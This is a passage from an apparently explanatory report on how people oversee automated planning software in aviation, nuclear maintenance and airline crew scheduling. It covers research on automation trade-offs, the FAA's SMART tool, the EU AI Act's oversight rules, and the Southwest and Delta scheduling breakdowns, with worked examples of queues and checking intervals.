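Some researchers doubt that the trade-off applies even to real control rooms. David Kaber was concerned that individual experiments on levels of automation showed inconsistent trends. In reply, Jamieson and Skraaning express reservations about using empirical data to predict performance on any reasonably complex system. They agree with Perrow that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, and would rather derive design principles from observations of complex work. In a later simulator study with licensed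 nuclear operators, they did not find the predicted trade-off. This is a serious challenge because these operators are more like the people the theory is meant to protect than most experimental participants are. Still, simulator studies with professional crews are usually small and can miss a moderate effect, and reactor operators are unusually well trained.

Researchers still disagree about the trade-off. Johnson (2025) describes it as clear and cites the meta-analysis in support. The evidence from cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found partial automation bad for drivers' workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. The trade-off is probably real for some tasks, but its size must depend on the task, the training and the type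 of failure. A planning company would do better to test its own planners on a day without the software than to rely on an estimate from control-room studies.

### Planning under time pressure

Cummings and Thornburg describe an experiment with unmanned vehicles that comes closer to planning than most of this research. Five vehicles had to search an area and track any targets they found. In one condition, the software made every plan and nobody changed it. In the other, a person could alter the vehicles' tasks or ask for new plans more often. The experiment also varied the time pressure, with intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds between replanning.

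People's involvement increased the number of targets found by more than 20% at all three intervals, so their judgment helped even when they didn't have hours to think. It also increased the area searched at the two shorter intervals. At 120 seconds the software searched about as much area alone, and the researchers suggest that longer intervals helped the software.

People could both change the plans and request them more often, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of their ideas from the value of extra replanning. Cummings and Thornburg also cite earlier research in which too much intervention made such systems perform worse. In 30 seconds, a planner can find out little that isn't already on the screen. A factory planner with a day can phone the plant, so the value of intervening there may come from information that isn't on the screen.

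### How NRC staff would keep reactor operators involved

New reactor designs are likely to be highly automated, so the NRC's staff have looked again at what operators should do. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 works, of which 111 discussed how to keep people involved. All 111 favoured dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between person and machine as conditions change, over a fixed division. For example, an assembly-line robot might take over more tasks when its human partner slows down and return them when the partner recovers. An operator with too little to do could also get some tasks back, which would keep manual skills in use.

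The literature also overwhelmingly recommended a moderate level of automation. In management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, while in management by exception it acts and informs the person, who can intervene within a set time.

These two options have opposite defaults. If the dispatcher is ill and nobody reads the schedule, management by consent leaves the plumbers without a new plan, while management by exception sends them out on an unchecked one. In a loosely coupled system, going without a new plan is often tolerable because the plumbers can phone in and ask. A company that chooses management by exception to save planners' time should be confident that somebody will check the schedule before the time to object runs out.

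The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about a quarter used mainly quantitative methods, and works that repeat the same recommendation are not independent tests of it. The search also left out any keyword with more than 1,000 results, apparently including "function allocation" and "levels of automation". The reviewers made up for some of this by following references, which added 44 works. They also excluded research on driving because they thought it too different from controlling a nuclear plant. There is at least as much reason to be cautious about applying the findings to planning.

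For planners, the most useful recommendation may be to practise. Dickerson and colleagues describe airport baggage screeners who receive training trials mixed in with real bags, and missile-defence operators who train on a copy of the real system. Planners can practise far more easily, without the simulator a reactor operator would need. The dispatcher could plan last Tuesday by hand, using only what the firm knew on Monday evening, and compare the result with the software's schedule and with what actually happened. Mistakes in the exercise would not affect customers.

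The review also shows how mistakes in slow work, such as maintenance, can damage a fast system. Some new reactors will have passive safety features, which use gravity, natural circulation or pressure differences to keep the reactor safe in an emergency. These reduce the need for people to act, but a maintenance worker can still disable one by leaving a valve closed or refitting a part wrongly. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island, where an operator found, eight minutes into the accident, that two closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. They had probably been closed since a test two days earlier. A maintenance planner may therefore have plenty of time to work and still affect how a plant responds in an emergency that unfolds within minutes, which is one reason nuclear plants plan their maintenance shutdowns so carefully.

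### Which findings carry over to planning

*Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) lists problems that automation can cause for its operators. Several, including lost skills and poor checking, can arise even when operators have enough time. People also make new kinds of error, such as typing 24 instead of 12 in a field that the dispatcher's old paper diary did not have.

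Joe and colleagues point out that a company can give automation the authority to act, but people always remain responsible. This applies to rotas as much as to reactors, so a company that lets software assign work still needs someone to answer for the result.

Other findings depend heavily on urgency, such as those about pilots who must work out what is happening while flying the aircraft. They become relevant when planners no longer have time to read a plan before acting on it, for instance during a large disruption.

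One recommendation for reactors may be the opposite of what works for planning. The IAEA recommends that systems fail gradually, so that operators don't suddenly have to take over a task they have rarely practised. In a control room with good instruments, a gradual failure gives people time to respond. But if the plumbing firm's estimates become a minute or two less accurate each month, it may be a year before anyone notices. Planning software should make its failures obvious, for example by refusing to issue a schedule when its stock list is a week old. The planner has time to deal with an abrupt refusal, and a plausible schedule would hide the problem.

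More frequent checks also shorten the delay. Suppose an error is equally likely to enter the schedule at any moment, someone checks every $k$ days, and each check has a separate chance $p$ of finding the error. The first check comes after $k/2$ days on average. People need $1/p$ checks on average to find the error, so the expected delay is

$$\frac{k}{2} + k\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) = k\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

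With a careful check every 30 days that finds 90% of errors, an error lasts about 18 days on average before it is found. With a weekly check that finds only half, it lasts ten and a half days. Frequent, slightly careless checks can therefore find errors sooner than thorough but rare ones when each check takes little effort.

The calculation assumes that a dispatcher who misses an error this week has a fresh chance to catch it next week. That is reasonable if the dispatcher was tired, but the school's missing boiler service will be just as invisible on later timelines. The dispatcher needs a different kind of check, such as comparing this June's jobs with last June's, which would show the missing school in a few minutes.

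## How do airlines and nuclear plants oversee their planning software?

Planners in aviation and nuclear power do much of their work at desks, hours or months before anyone carries out the plan. Dispatchers, traffic managers and maintenance schedulers use software that is only loosely coupled to the aircraft or plant, so they usually have time to question a plan. If they miss a mistake, pilots or control room operators may discover it when they have no time to question the plan themselves.

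Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The airline had lengthened the interval between greasings of a screw mechanism that moves part of the tail, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the change. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the mechanism's threads had worn away because they were not greased enough, and listed the longer interval as a contributing cause. Like the plumbing firm's boiler service, the interval was a planning decision that people had years to reconsider.

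### A flight plan and its two signatures

Before an airline flight, planning software calculates a route, altitudes and fuel. A dispatcher on the ground checks the plan and can change it, and the captain reviews it before departure. The FAA licenses US dispatchers, who share legal responsibility for an aircraft's safety with its pilots (Fortune, 2021).

| | Can see | Can change | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
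| Planning software | The forecasts, aircraft data and airspace limits in its records | The proposed route, altitudes and fuel | Plans that break one of its constraints |
| Dispatcher | The same data, other flights, and what people report | The plan before departure, and a new plan during the flight | To sign the release, or to let the flight continue as planned |
| Captain | The aircraft, its maintenance log and the weather ahead | The plan, by agreement with the dispatcher, or whatever safety requires in an emergency | To sign the release, or to continue as planned |

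*Subpart T—Flight Operations*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for airlines. For scheduled airlines, section 121.533 makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight, and must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned, so the captain's doubts are enough even if the dispatcher doesn't share them.

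eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires the pilot in command and the dispatcher to sign the dispatch release, and only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch. An airline could therefore have a program draft every plan, but a dispatcher would still have to decide on each one.

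In an emergency that requires an immediate decision, the captain may depart from the rules as far as safety demands. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency during a flight must inform the captain, find out what the captain decides and have the decision recorded. The dispatcher may act alone only if they cannot reach the captain. Whoever declares the emergency must report any deviation in writing, and a dispatcher must do so within ten days. These overrides therefore come with an explanation, unlike most overrides of warehouse or retail software.

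The rules also require some feedback. Captains who meet weather that they believe other flights must know about to stay safe must report it to a ground station as soon as practicable. They must also make sure that every mechanical fault during a flight is in the maintenance log by the end of that flight, and check the earlier entries before the next flight.

A second signature helps most when the second person knows something the first does not. Suppose 100 flight plans are unsafe, and in 40 of them the only flaw is in a forecast that both people rely on. If each person independently catches half of the other 60, one person finds 30 flawed plans and two find 45. The real number may be lower than 45, because the same early recommendation can sway both people, as the experiment with the two storms suggested. A third reviewer with the same forecast would add only seven or eight. A report from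 a pilot already flying near the storm could expose some of the 40 that reviewers relying on the forecast cannot find.

### Route advice at Alaska Airlines

By July 2021, some Alaska Airlines dispatchers had used Flyways, an AI program from the startup Air Space Intelligence, for about a year. Alaska Airlines says the program analyses weather, winds, turbulence, airspace limits and traffic, and recommends routes to dispatchers and pilots. After a six-month trial, the airline began using it for all its flights in the 48 contiguous states.

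Alaska Business Magazine reports that during the trial, Flyways found a way to save distance and fuel on 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. If each of those flights had one recommendation, dispatchers changed the route of about one flight in five. The acceptance rate doesn't show how carefully they checked the recommendations. They may have rejected the other 68% because they had information that the program lacked, or they may not have had time to open them. Recommendations were also easy to ignore, because dispatchers already had a workable plan and risked only some extra fuel.

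Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the trial saved 480,000 gallons of fuel and 4,600 tons of carbon emissions. Burning a gallon of jet fuel releases about 9.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the emissions figure was almost certainly calculated from the fuel figure. Both figures appear to come from the airline and its supplier. Any such saving is partly an estimate, because nobody flew the routes that the dispatchers replaced. The trial also took place when the pandemic had reduced air traffic, so it is weak evidence of how well the program avoids congestion in a normal year.

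### AI in US air traffic planning

In June 2026 Air Space Intelligence won a 12-year, $875 million FAA contract that includes SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a tool for planning traffic across many airlines at once. The FAA introduced SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September and announced on 10 November that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 US en-route control centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

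SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that specialists in Washington review SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities concerned. Local managers then decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

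According to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and about 30 hours saved in total. The sample is small even for estimating fuel savings, and it provides almost no evidence about rare dangerous errors.

More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART in a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had understood that the FAA would evaluate the tool for 90 days before using it nationwide, but the FAA expanded its use after 50. Several sources had told them that frontline staff received a few days' notice of the launch, or none. They asked whether controllers could override a recommendation after a local manager had accepted it, and whether anyone logged such overrides. They also cited a White House memorandum that classes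 AI in traffic control as "high-impact" and therefore requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. They asked whether the Department of Transportation had applied the memorandum to SMART.

Days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked Congress's audit office to examine SMART, worried that it might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received nothing substantive to show that the FAA had properly validated the system. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The opposition has political reasons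 to attack a signature programme, and the FAA may have done tests that it hasn't shared. If so, the FAA could settle much of the dispute by publishing them. The independent audit is still only a request, although SMART is in use nationwide.

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures across the country for more than four hours. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART could not have contributed, because it only makes recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

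This argument about that failure is convincing, but people can still act on a bad recommendation. For example, the staffing data might list a controller who has gone home ill, and SMART might suggest sending ten extra flights through that controller's area. The local manager knows who is at work and can refuse. If the manager accepts the advice without checking, the remaining controllers will have more aircraft to keep apart and far less time to think.

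### From outage schedule to control room

Nuclear plants have a similar chain of approval, but the hazard often comes from the combination of jobs. A US reactor typically shuts down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and workers do thousands of maintenance jobs during the outage. The plant has to keep the fuel cool and covered with water throughout.

Planners usually begin with a draft schedule that accounts for how long each job takes, who can do it and which jobs must come first. Reviewers then check which safety functions remain available at each stage, and planners move jobs that conflict. On the day, the control room must give permission before workers isolate equipment, because the plant may no longer be in the state the planners assumed.

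Section 50.65(a)(4) of the US nuclear regulator's rules requires the company that holds a plant's licence to assess and manage any increase in risk from maintenance before doing the work, according to the NRC's *Related Documents and Other Resources*. A parallel rule in Part 53, a newer licensing framework, includes tests as well as repairs in "maintenance", according to the text on the website CustomsMobile.

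The NRC introduced this duty because plants had often skipped the assessment when it was only a recommendation. Inspectors had found many cases in which a plant took equipment out of service without assessing safety, and some of these significantly increased risk, according to the NRC (1997). The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance* (1998) proposed that plants assess the combined effect of everything out of service, because a job that is safe on its own can be dangerous alongside another.

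Suppose a plant in an outage has two cooling pumps, A and B, and needs only one. Electrical supply 1 powers pump A, and supply 2 powers pump B. One crew has to replace a seal on pump A, and another has to test a circuit breaker on supply 2.

| Work under way | Pump A | Pump B | Pumps able to cool the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Available | Available | 2 |
| Seal on pump A | Dismantled | Available | 1 |
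| Breaker on supply 2 | Available | No power | 1 |
| Both jobs | Dismantled | No power | 0 |

The jobs need different crews and tools, and may be in different buildings, so software that checks only for clashes between people and equipment will happily schedule them together. It needs to know that pump B depends on supply 2, and that at least one pump must work. If $s_1$ and $f_1$ are the start and finish of the seal job, and $s_2$ and $f_2$ those of the breaker test, the missing constraint is

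$$f_1 \le s_2 \quad \text{or} \quad f_2 \le s_1.$$

A schedule that puts the seal job on Monday and Tuesday and the breaker job on Wednesday meets this constraint. But if the seal job runs into Wednesday and nobody reports it, the second crew will arrive as scheduled to cut the power to the only working pump, and the schedule will still look safe. The control room can prevent the overlap by checking the actual state of pump A before it lets the crew open the breaker.

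How much time people would have to recover depends on when the overlap happens. Ignoring heat losses, the time for cooling water to reach boiling point is

$$t = \frac{m c\,\Delta T}{P},$$

where $m$ is the mass of water, $c$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (about 4.18 kilojoules), $\Delta T$ is the rise in temperature and $P$ is the heat from the fuel. Suppose the fuel gives off 10 megawatts and the water starts at 40°C. With 100 tonnes of water around the fuel, boiling begins after about 42 minutes. With 1,500 tonnes, after workers have flooded the pool above the reactor, it takes more than ten hours. Planners can therefore gain a lot of slack by moving work on the cooling system to a stage with more water, even if the work itself takes just as long.

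Plants also do some maintenance while the reactor is running, which leaves less to do in the outage. Guidance from the NRC warns that this can inadvertently reduce safety margins without proper controls. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses multiplies the added risk by the time it lasts. If a job raises the chance of damage to the reactor core from 2 to 6 in 100,000 per year, and takes three days, it adds

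$$\frac{6 - 2}{100{,}000} \times \frac{3}{365} \approx 0.0000003,$$

or about one in three million. The guidance advises plants not to choose an arrangement that adds more than one in 100,000. Calculations like this depend on a correct list of what is out of service, so a late job that nobody has reported would make the result wrong as well as the schedule.

The duty also covers unplanned repairs. An early version of the NRC's inspection procedure, *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2000), told inspectors to sample about five to eight planned or unplanned jobs. A sample that small can test a plant's method but will miss most individual mistakes. Current guidance from the NRC (2026) treats failing to assess risk adequately and failing to manage it as separate faults. In the example, a reviewer who didn't notice that the two jobs conflict would commit the first fault,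 and control room staff who knew about the conflict but allowed the breaker test anyway would commit the second.

So far, AI in nuclear work planning has mainly been used to handle documents. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that staff at its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use a generative AI program to search technical documents. Idaho National Laboratory has developed a program called MIRACLE that sorts the reports workers write when they find a fault. Planners still decide the order of jobs, but both programs can affect what planners know. If a program classifies a report of a leaking valve as routine, the people reviewing the outage schedule may never read it.

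### What the EU's AI Act would add

The American duties apply whether a plan comes from an AI model or a person. The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the software, and its strictest requirements for planning tools apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

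Whether the Act treats planning software as high-risk depends on the software's purpose. Its high-risk list includes AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. Software that gives Ana a boiler job because she has a gas licence probably doesn't fit that description. It probably would if it learned from past jobs that Ben is slow with old radiators and stopped sending him to them. The list also covers safety components used in managing road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A program that only puts outage jobs in order may not count as a safety component, but one that decides which safety equipment a plant can switch off is more likely to.

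Air traffic is not on that list, so a European equivalent of SMART or Flyways might not count as high-risk, though aviation law would still apply. The White House memorandum that the lawmakers cited lists traffic control. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements for uses on the EU's list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| | US airline flights | US nuclear maintenance | High-risk AI in the EU |
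|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Captain and dispatcher, jointly, with the airline responsible for operational control | The company that holds the plant's licence | The software's provider and the organisation using it |
| What they must do | Sign only if both believe the flight is safe | Assess and manage the added risk before the work | Make oversight possible and give it to competent people with authority |
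| What triggers it | Each flight | Each maintenance activity | Use of AI for a listed purpose |

The EU's approach addresses whether the software gives its overseer a fair chance of finding a mistake, which the American rules mostly leave to the company. But Article 14 doesn't require a named person to approve each plan. A company could buy software with excellent override buttons and assign it to someone who has to check 200 plans in a morning. Regulators and courts would then have to decide whether that person had the "support" Article 26 requires.

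### Can the person who signs say no?

The captain has the clearest authority to refuse of anyone in these chains, but the crew of Flight 261 still came under pressure. They had trouble controlling the aircraft and wanted to divert to Los Angeles. The NTSB found that the airline's dispatch staff appeared to have tried to influence them to continue to San Francisco. The crew decided to divert, but they had to discuss the schedule while dealing with a failing tail. The NTSB later recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule, according to an FAA advisory circular.

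A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour, extending a nuclear outage by a day costs almost a million dollars. A reviewer who separates the two pump jobs in the draft schedule may cost the plant nothing, but a shift manager who stops the breaker crew on Wednesday may delay the whole outage. It therefore makes sense to raise objections while the plan is still a draft whenever possible.

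It is harder for the law to guarantee planners time to check a plan than authority to reject it. US rules generally limit dispatchers to ten hours on duty and require airlines to employ enough of them for proper control, but they set no minimum time for checking a flight. A local manager who learned about SMART a few days before its launch could lawfully reject its advice, but would have had little basis for judging when to reject it.

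Companies can find out whether people can refuse a plan in practice by reviewing the last few refusals, including how long each delay lasted and what happened to the person who refused. If nobody has refused a plan in years, the plans may be very good, or people may be signing whatever arrives. Planting errors in the plans, such as scheduling both pump jobs on the same day, would help companies tell which explanation is right.

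## What happens when events outrun the planners?

In December 2022, Southwest Airlines' crew schedulers had the authority to change their software's plans, but the airline cancelled flights faster than the schedulers could enter the changes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) states that the airline cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights between 21 December and 2 January, disrupting travel for over two million passengers. Fortune (2023) reports that the airline put its losses at more than $1.1 billion.

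### Nine days at Southwest

At Southwest Airlines, a program known as Baker proposed changes to aircraft and passenger routes, and another, SkySolver, found crews for flights. Casey Murray, president of the pilots' union, told US senators that Baker took little account of crews, and that SkySolver's separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants could conflict with Baker's plan (Murray, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*).

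Crews generally worked three days of flights at a time. If the airline cancelled a crew's first flight, their later flights had no crew unless the original crew caught up or a reserve crew took over.

The storm stopped nearly all flights at Denver from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December, and at Chicago Midway from midday on 22 December to the end of the next day. Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told the same hearing that these were the airline's two largest stations and the home bases of a quarter of its flight crews. The airline normally cancels flights in batches well before a storm. This time the cold was worse than forecast, and communication between the control centre, the airports and the crew schedulers deteriorated. Watterson (2023), in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, says this led to a stream of cancellations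 shortly before departure. Murray adds that on 22 December schedulers had already planned the next day around delays and rest limits, and had to start again.

By 24 December the main problem was crew scheduling. Crews phoned in for assignments and waited for hours. A press report in the AI Incident Database mentions screenshots showing hold times of eight hours or more. The scheduling systems lost track of some crew members, so schedulers traced them by hand, which meant more calls and longer waits. Eventually the schedulers told the dispatchers they could not take any more queries.

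SkySolver could not help with old gaps in the schedule. Suppose a crew is due to fly from Denver to Phoenix at 10:00 and on to Oakland at 14:00, and the airline cancels the first flight at 9:50. If a scheduler enters the cancellation by 11:00, the software can look for another crew in Phoenix to fly to Oakland. If the scheduler waits until 15:00, the Oakland flight's departure time has also passed, and the record still shows the original crew in Oakland that evening, ready to fly the next day. Somebody has to find out where they are and when they last rested before the software can use them again.

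Schedulers therefore matched crews and aircraft by hand. They spent several days getting close to a solution, but then another disruption undid their work, according to a message from Watterson quoted by Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2022). In AviationPros' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan Talks about the Holiday Meltdown* (2023), the chief executive likewise recalls that the airline had a good plan on both 24 and 25 December for clearing the problem overnight, but was in worse shape than expected on the morning of 26 December.

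That day, managers decided to cut daily departures from a holiday peak of about 4,000 to about 1,500, starting on 27 December. They kept enough flights to bring crews in from their bases, and moved aircraft to where they were needed. Murray counts 517 empty flights during the whole disruption. The normal schedule resumed on 30 December.

Murray doesn't dispute that Southwest needed a reset, but argues that it cut flights "with an axe". The airline cancelled flights it considered uncrewed, although nearly all of them still had a captain and first officer assigned, and this separated more crews from their aircraft. The argument is hard to assess because pilots assigned in an unreliable record may not have been at the airport. The quick return to a full schedule is good evidence that the cut worked, but a smaller or better-chosen one might have worked too.

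### How much was the software to blame?

Southwest's executives gave different explanations. In December, Watterson said in a message that the airline had legal crews and available aircraft, but that its technology could not match them. In February he testified that the crew software "didn't stop working" but could not reassign crews because their schedules were out of date. He called a lack of winter resilience the root cause. In Axios' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan on rebuilding reputation* (2023), Jordan went further and insisted that "it wasn't a technology event", although the software had ended up working on problems that had already passed. The new chief information officer, Lauren Woods, acknowledged "feature gaps". In *How Southwest’s new CIO plans to rebuild the airline’s technology* (Hinchliffe and Crowley, 2023), she explained that the automated systems were built for problems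 with future flights.

The union was harsher about the technology at first, and its vice president called the infrastructure behind the scheduling software "vastly outdated" (Fortune, 2022). In his testimony, Murray also criticised the technology, but pointed out that other airlines had used SkySolver through the same storm without trouble. He blamed Southwest's scheduling practices and its patchwork of programs, and said the union had been warning the company since 2014. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida had led to a similar failure, with more than 2,200 cancellations.

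The U.S. Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for overwhelmed customer phone lines, late flight notices and late refunds. *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) explains that the department also closed an investigation into unrealistic scheduling without deciding whether Southwest had broken the rules. Southwest denied any violation. The department made no finding about SkySolver, the crew software, so the size of the penalty is not evidence about the software.

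The airline's and the union's accounts of how the failure happened largely agree, even though the airline had reason to play down the role of its technology and the union had reason to blame management. The software had no function for repairing old gaps and lacked current information about crews. Other airlines' experience suggests that the missing function mattered much less if a company never built up such a backlog. Even with that function, the software could not have assigned a crew whose location nobody had entered.

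### Why a new plan is already out of date

Schedulers can work at full capacity and still fall behind. In an invented example, eight schedulers each process ten changes an hour, or 80 in total. If 120 changes arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 40 an hour, and after six hours 240 changes are waiting. A change that joins the queue then will wait three hours. If arrivals then fall to 20 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 60 an hour and takes four hours to clear. If they fall only to 70, clearing it takes 24 hours.

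Now suppose the airline runs a solver, a program that computes a new crew plan, and the run takes 30 minutes. The airline starts it after five and a half hours, when 220 changes have not yet been entered. Another 60 arrive during the run, so the plan that comes out at the six-hour mark does not account for 280 changes.

How much damage this does depends on the number of crews. Suppose there are 300, and each change affects one of them at random. The share of crews with at least one change missing from the plan is

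$$1 - \left(\frac{299}{300}\right)^{280} \approx 61\%.$$

The table compares this with a much faster solver and with a shorter queue. In each case the plan comes out at the six-hour mark.

| | Changes missing from the plan | Crews affected |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute solver, schedulers behind | 280 | 61% |
| One-minute solver, schedulers behind | About 240 | 55% |
| 30-minute solver, no backlog at the start | 60 | 18% |

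Making the solver thirty times faster helps far less than clearing the queue in front of it, because the faster program still works from a record about two hours behind events.

Waiting also creates work, as it did for Southwest's schedulers. Suppose each waiting change leads to one extra call every four hours, from a crew asking what to do, and each call takes as long to handle as a change. With $Q$ items waiting, the backlog grows every hour by

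$$120 + \frac{Q}{4} - 80 = 40 + \frac{Q}{4}.$$

After six hours the backlog reaches about 557 instead of 240. It now produces about 139 calls an hour by itself, so it would keep growing even if no new changes arrived. In practice some callers give up, but a company in this position can't just wait for the weather to improve. It has to add capacity or remove work from the queue. Southwest's cut probably removed work, because nobody has to find a crew for a cancelled flight.

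### When the slack runs out

On an ordinary day, Southwest's planners could tolerate a late report because a reserve crew could replace a missing one, and a pilot with several legal working hours left could wait for a delayed aircraft. The storm used up much of this slack. Murray also criticises managers for trying to save money by calling on reserve pilots before overtime volunteers. More than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours, and crews without hotel rooms could not get the rest they needed before flying again.

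Once an airline has no reserve crew left, one missing flight attendant can ground an aircraft. Its pilots then miss their next flight, and the crew waiting for that aircraft elsewhere may run out of legal working time. An error that would normally affect one departure then affects several.

The earlier inequality $d + r < S$ shows how the planners run out of time. If a crew gap arises two hours before departure, $S$ is two hours. If the report then spends three hours in the queue, $d$ alone exceeds $S$, and the inequality fails even if a scheduler could fix the gap in a minute. Without slack, a loosely coupled planning system leaves people as little time as tightly coupled automation does, but the software still has no sensors of its own. By Perrow's criteria, the airline's work had become tightly coupled, although its software still depended on phone calls, much as the grid operator's software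 had in the 2003 blackout.

Slack costs money in years when nothing goes wrong. In the hearing record published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2024), Sharon Pinkerton of the trade group Airlines for America said that airlines had cut their 2022 schedules by 15% and needed 5% to 15% more staff to fly a smaller schedule. But extra pilots alone would not have solved Southwest's problem. During the disruption, 1,000 to 2,500 of its pilots a day were travelling as passengers, often because schedulers could not match them with a flight.

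### Delta after the CrowdStrike outage

A crew-tracking system can also fall behind without a storm. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main US competitors recovered sooner. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told customers that one crew-tracking tool could not effectively process the unprecedented number of changes that followed the shutdown.

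Delta said that about half of its systems ran on Windows and that technicians had to repair and restart the affected ones by hand. The applications then had to synchronise with one another. Crew tracking took the longest and needed the most manual work, although Delta considered itself fully staffed. Restarting a computer restores the program, but crews may have moved, exceeded their hours or gone to a hotel since the program's data was last updated.

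Weather had displaced the crews at Southwest, while the computer failure caused the first cancellations at Delta. Both airlines then had people and aircraft available but could not match them quickly enough. Delta's case also shows that a company can lose its planning software and its usual means of correcting the records at the same time.

The companies disagreed about why Delta recovered so slowly. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and sued it in October 2024, after estimating that the disruption had cost about $500 million. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's ageing technology. A lawyer for Microsoft claimed that the crew-tracking system ran on other companies' technology, not Windows. All three companies had money or reputation at stake. If Microsoft was right, the connections between systems are an even greater concern, because a tracking system whose own servers are working can still fall behind when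 the programs that supply its data stop.

### What the airlines changed

Southwest's first changes relied on people. By mid-January 2023 it had trained about 100 employees to help with basic crew scheduling in an emergency. It also let crews electronically send some information they previously had to phone in. Managers strengthened a dashboard that warns them when cancellations and other indicators approach set limits.

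The crew software's supplier developed an upgrade for working through a backlog of broken schedules. Watterson told senators on 9 February that it would go live the next day (Senate Commerce Committee, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023). In its own review, Southwest Airlines (2023) blamed inadequate winter equipment, waves of late cancellations that outpaced manual work, and poor communication between teams. The company put network planning and daily operations under one senior leader and began buying de-icing trucks and 200 more engine covers.

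By December 2025 Southwest had spent more than $112.4 million on its operations control centre, including software to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. The U.S. Department of Transportation credited this spending against the last $11 million of Southwest's cash penalty. The department's *Consent Order* (2025) reports that the airline ranked third of ten for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022, and attributes the improvement to the investments.

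That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Watterson had testified that Southwest was already third for punctuality in January 2023, before the crew software upgrade went live, and because rankings mostly reflect ordinary days. A closer test came on 11 January 2023, when a failure at the FAA halted US departures for nearly two hours. Southwest cancelled more than 400 flights, called in some of its reserve schedulers and was back to normal the next day. But a two-hour halt leaves crews much closer to their recorded positions than a three-day storm does. The airline could learn more by running the changes from December 2022 through its current software at their original pace, with its current schedulers handling them. Murray asked Congress to press for full-scale simulations and exercises of this sort.

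Delta appears to have published much less about what it changed. Its most visible response has been the lawsuit, which a Georgia judge largely allowed to proceed in May 2025. The case may settle who pays for the outage, but it can't show whether the crew-tracking tool would cope with another one.

### Plans that are easier to change

Research on fire-fighting, military command and control rooms suggests that organisations should build flexibility into a plan while they still have time. A detailed plan whose parts all depend on one another is hard to change once it is under way. Klein and Pierce (2001) described a battalion commander who realised that a plan was running into trouble and knew how to alter it, but kept to it because too many groups would have had to be told of the change over unreliable communications.

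In a 1995 experiment with simulated emergencies, Brehmer and Svenmarck found that time pressure did more harm when team members had to communicate through a leader than when they could all communicate directly. Southwest's crews had a similar bottleneck. Murray reports that pilots travelling as passengers sometimes could not take over the flight they were on, even when this would have saved it from cancellation.

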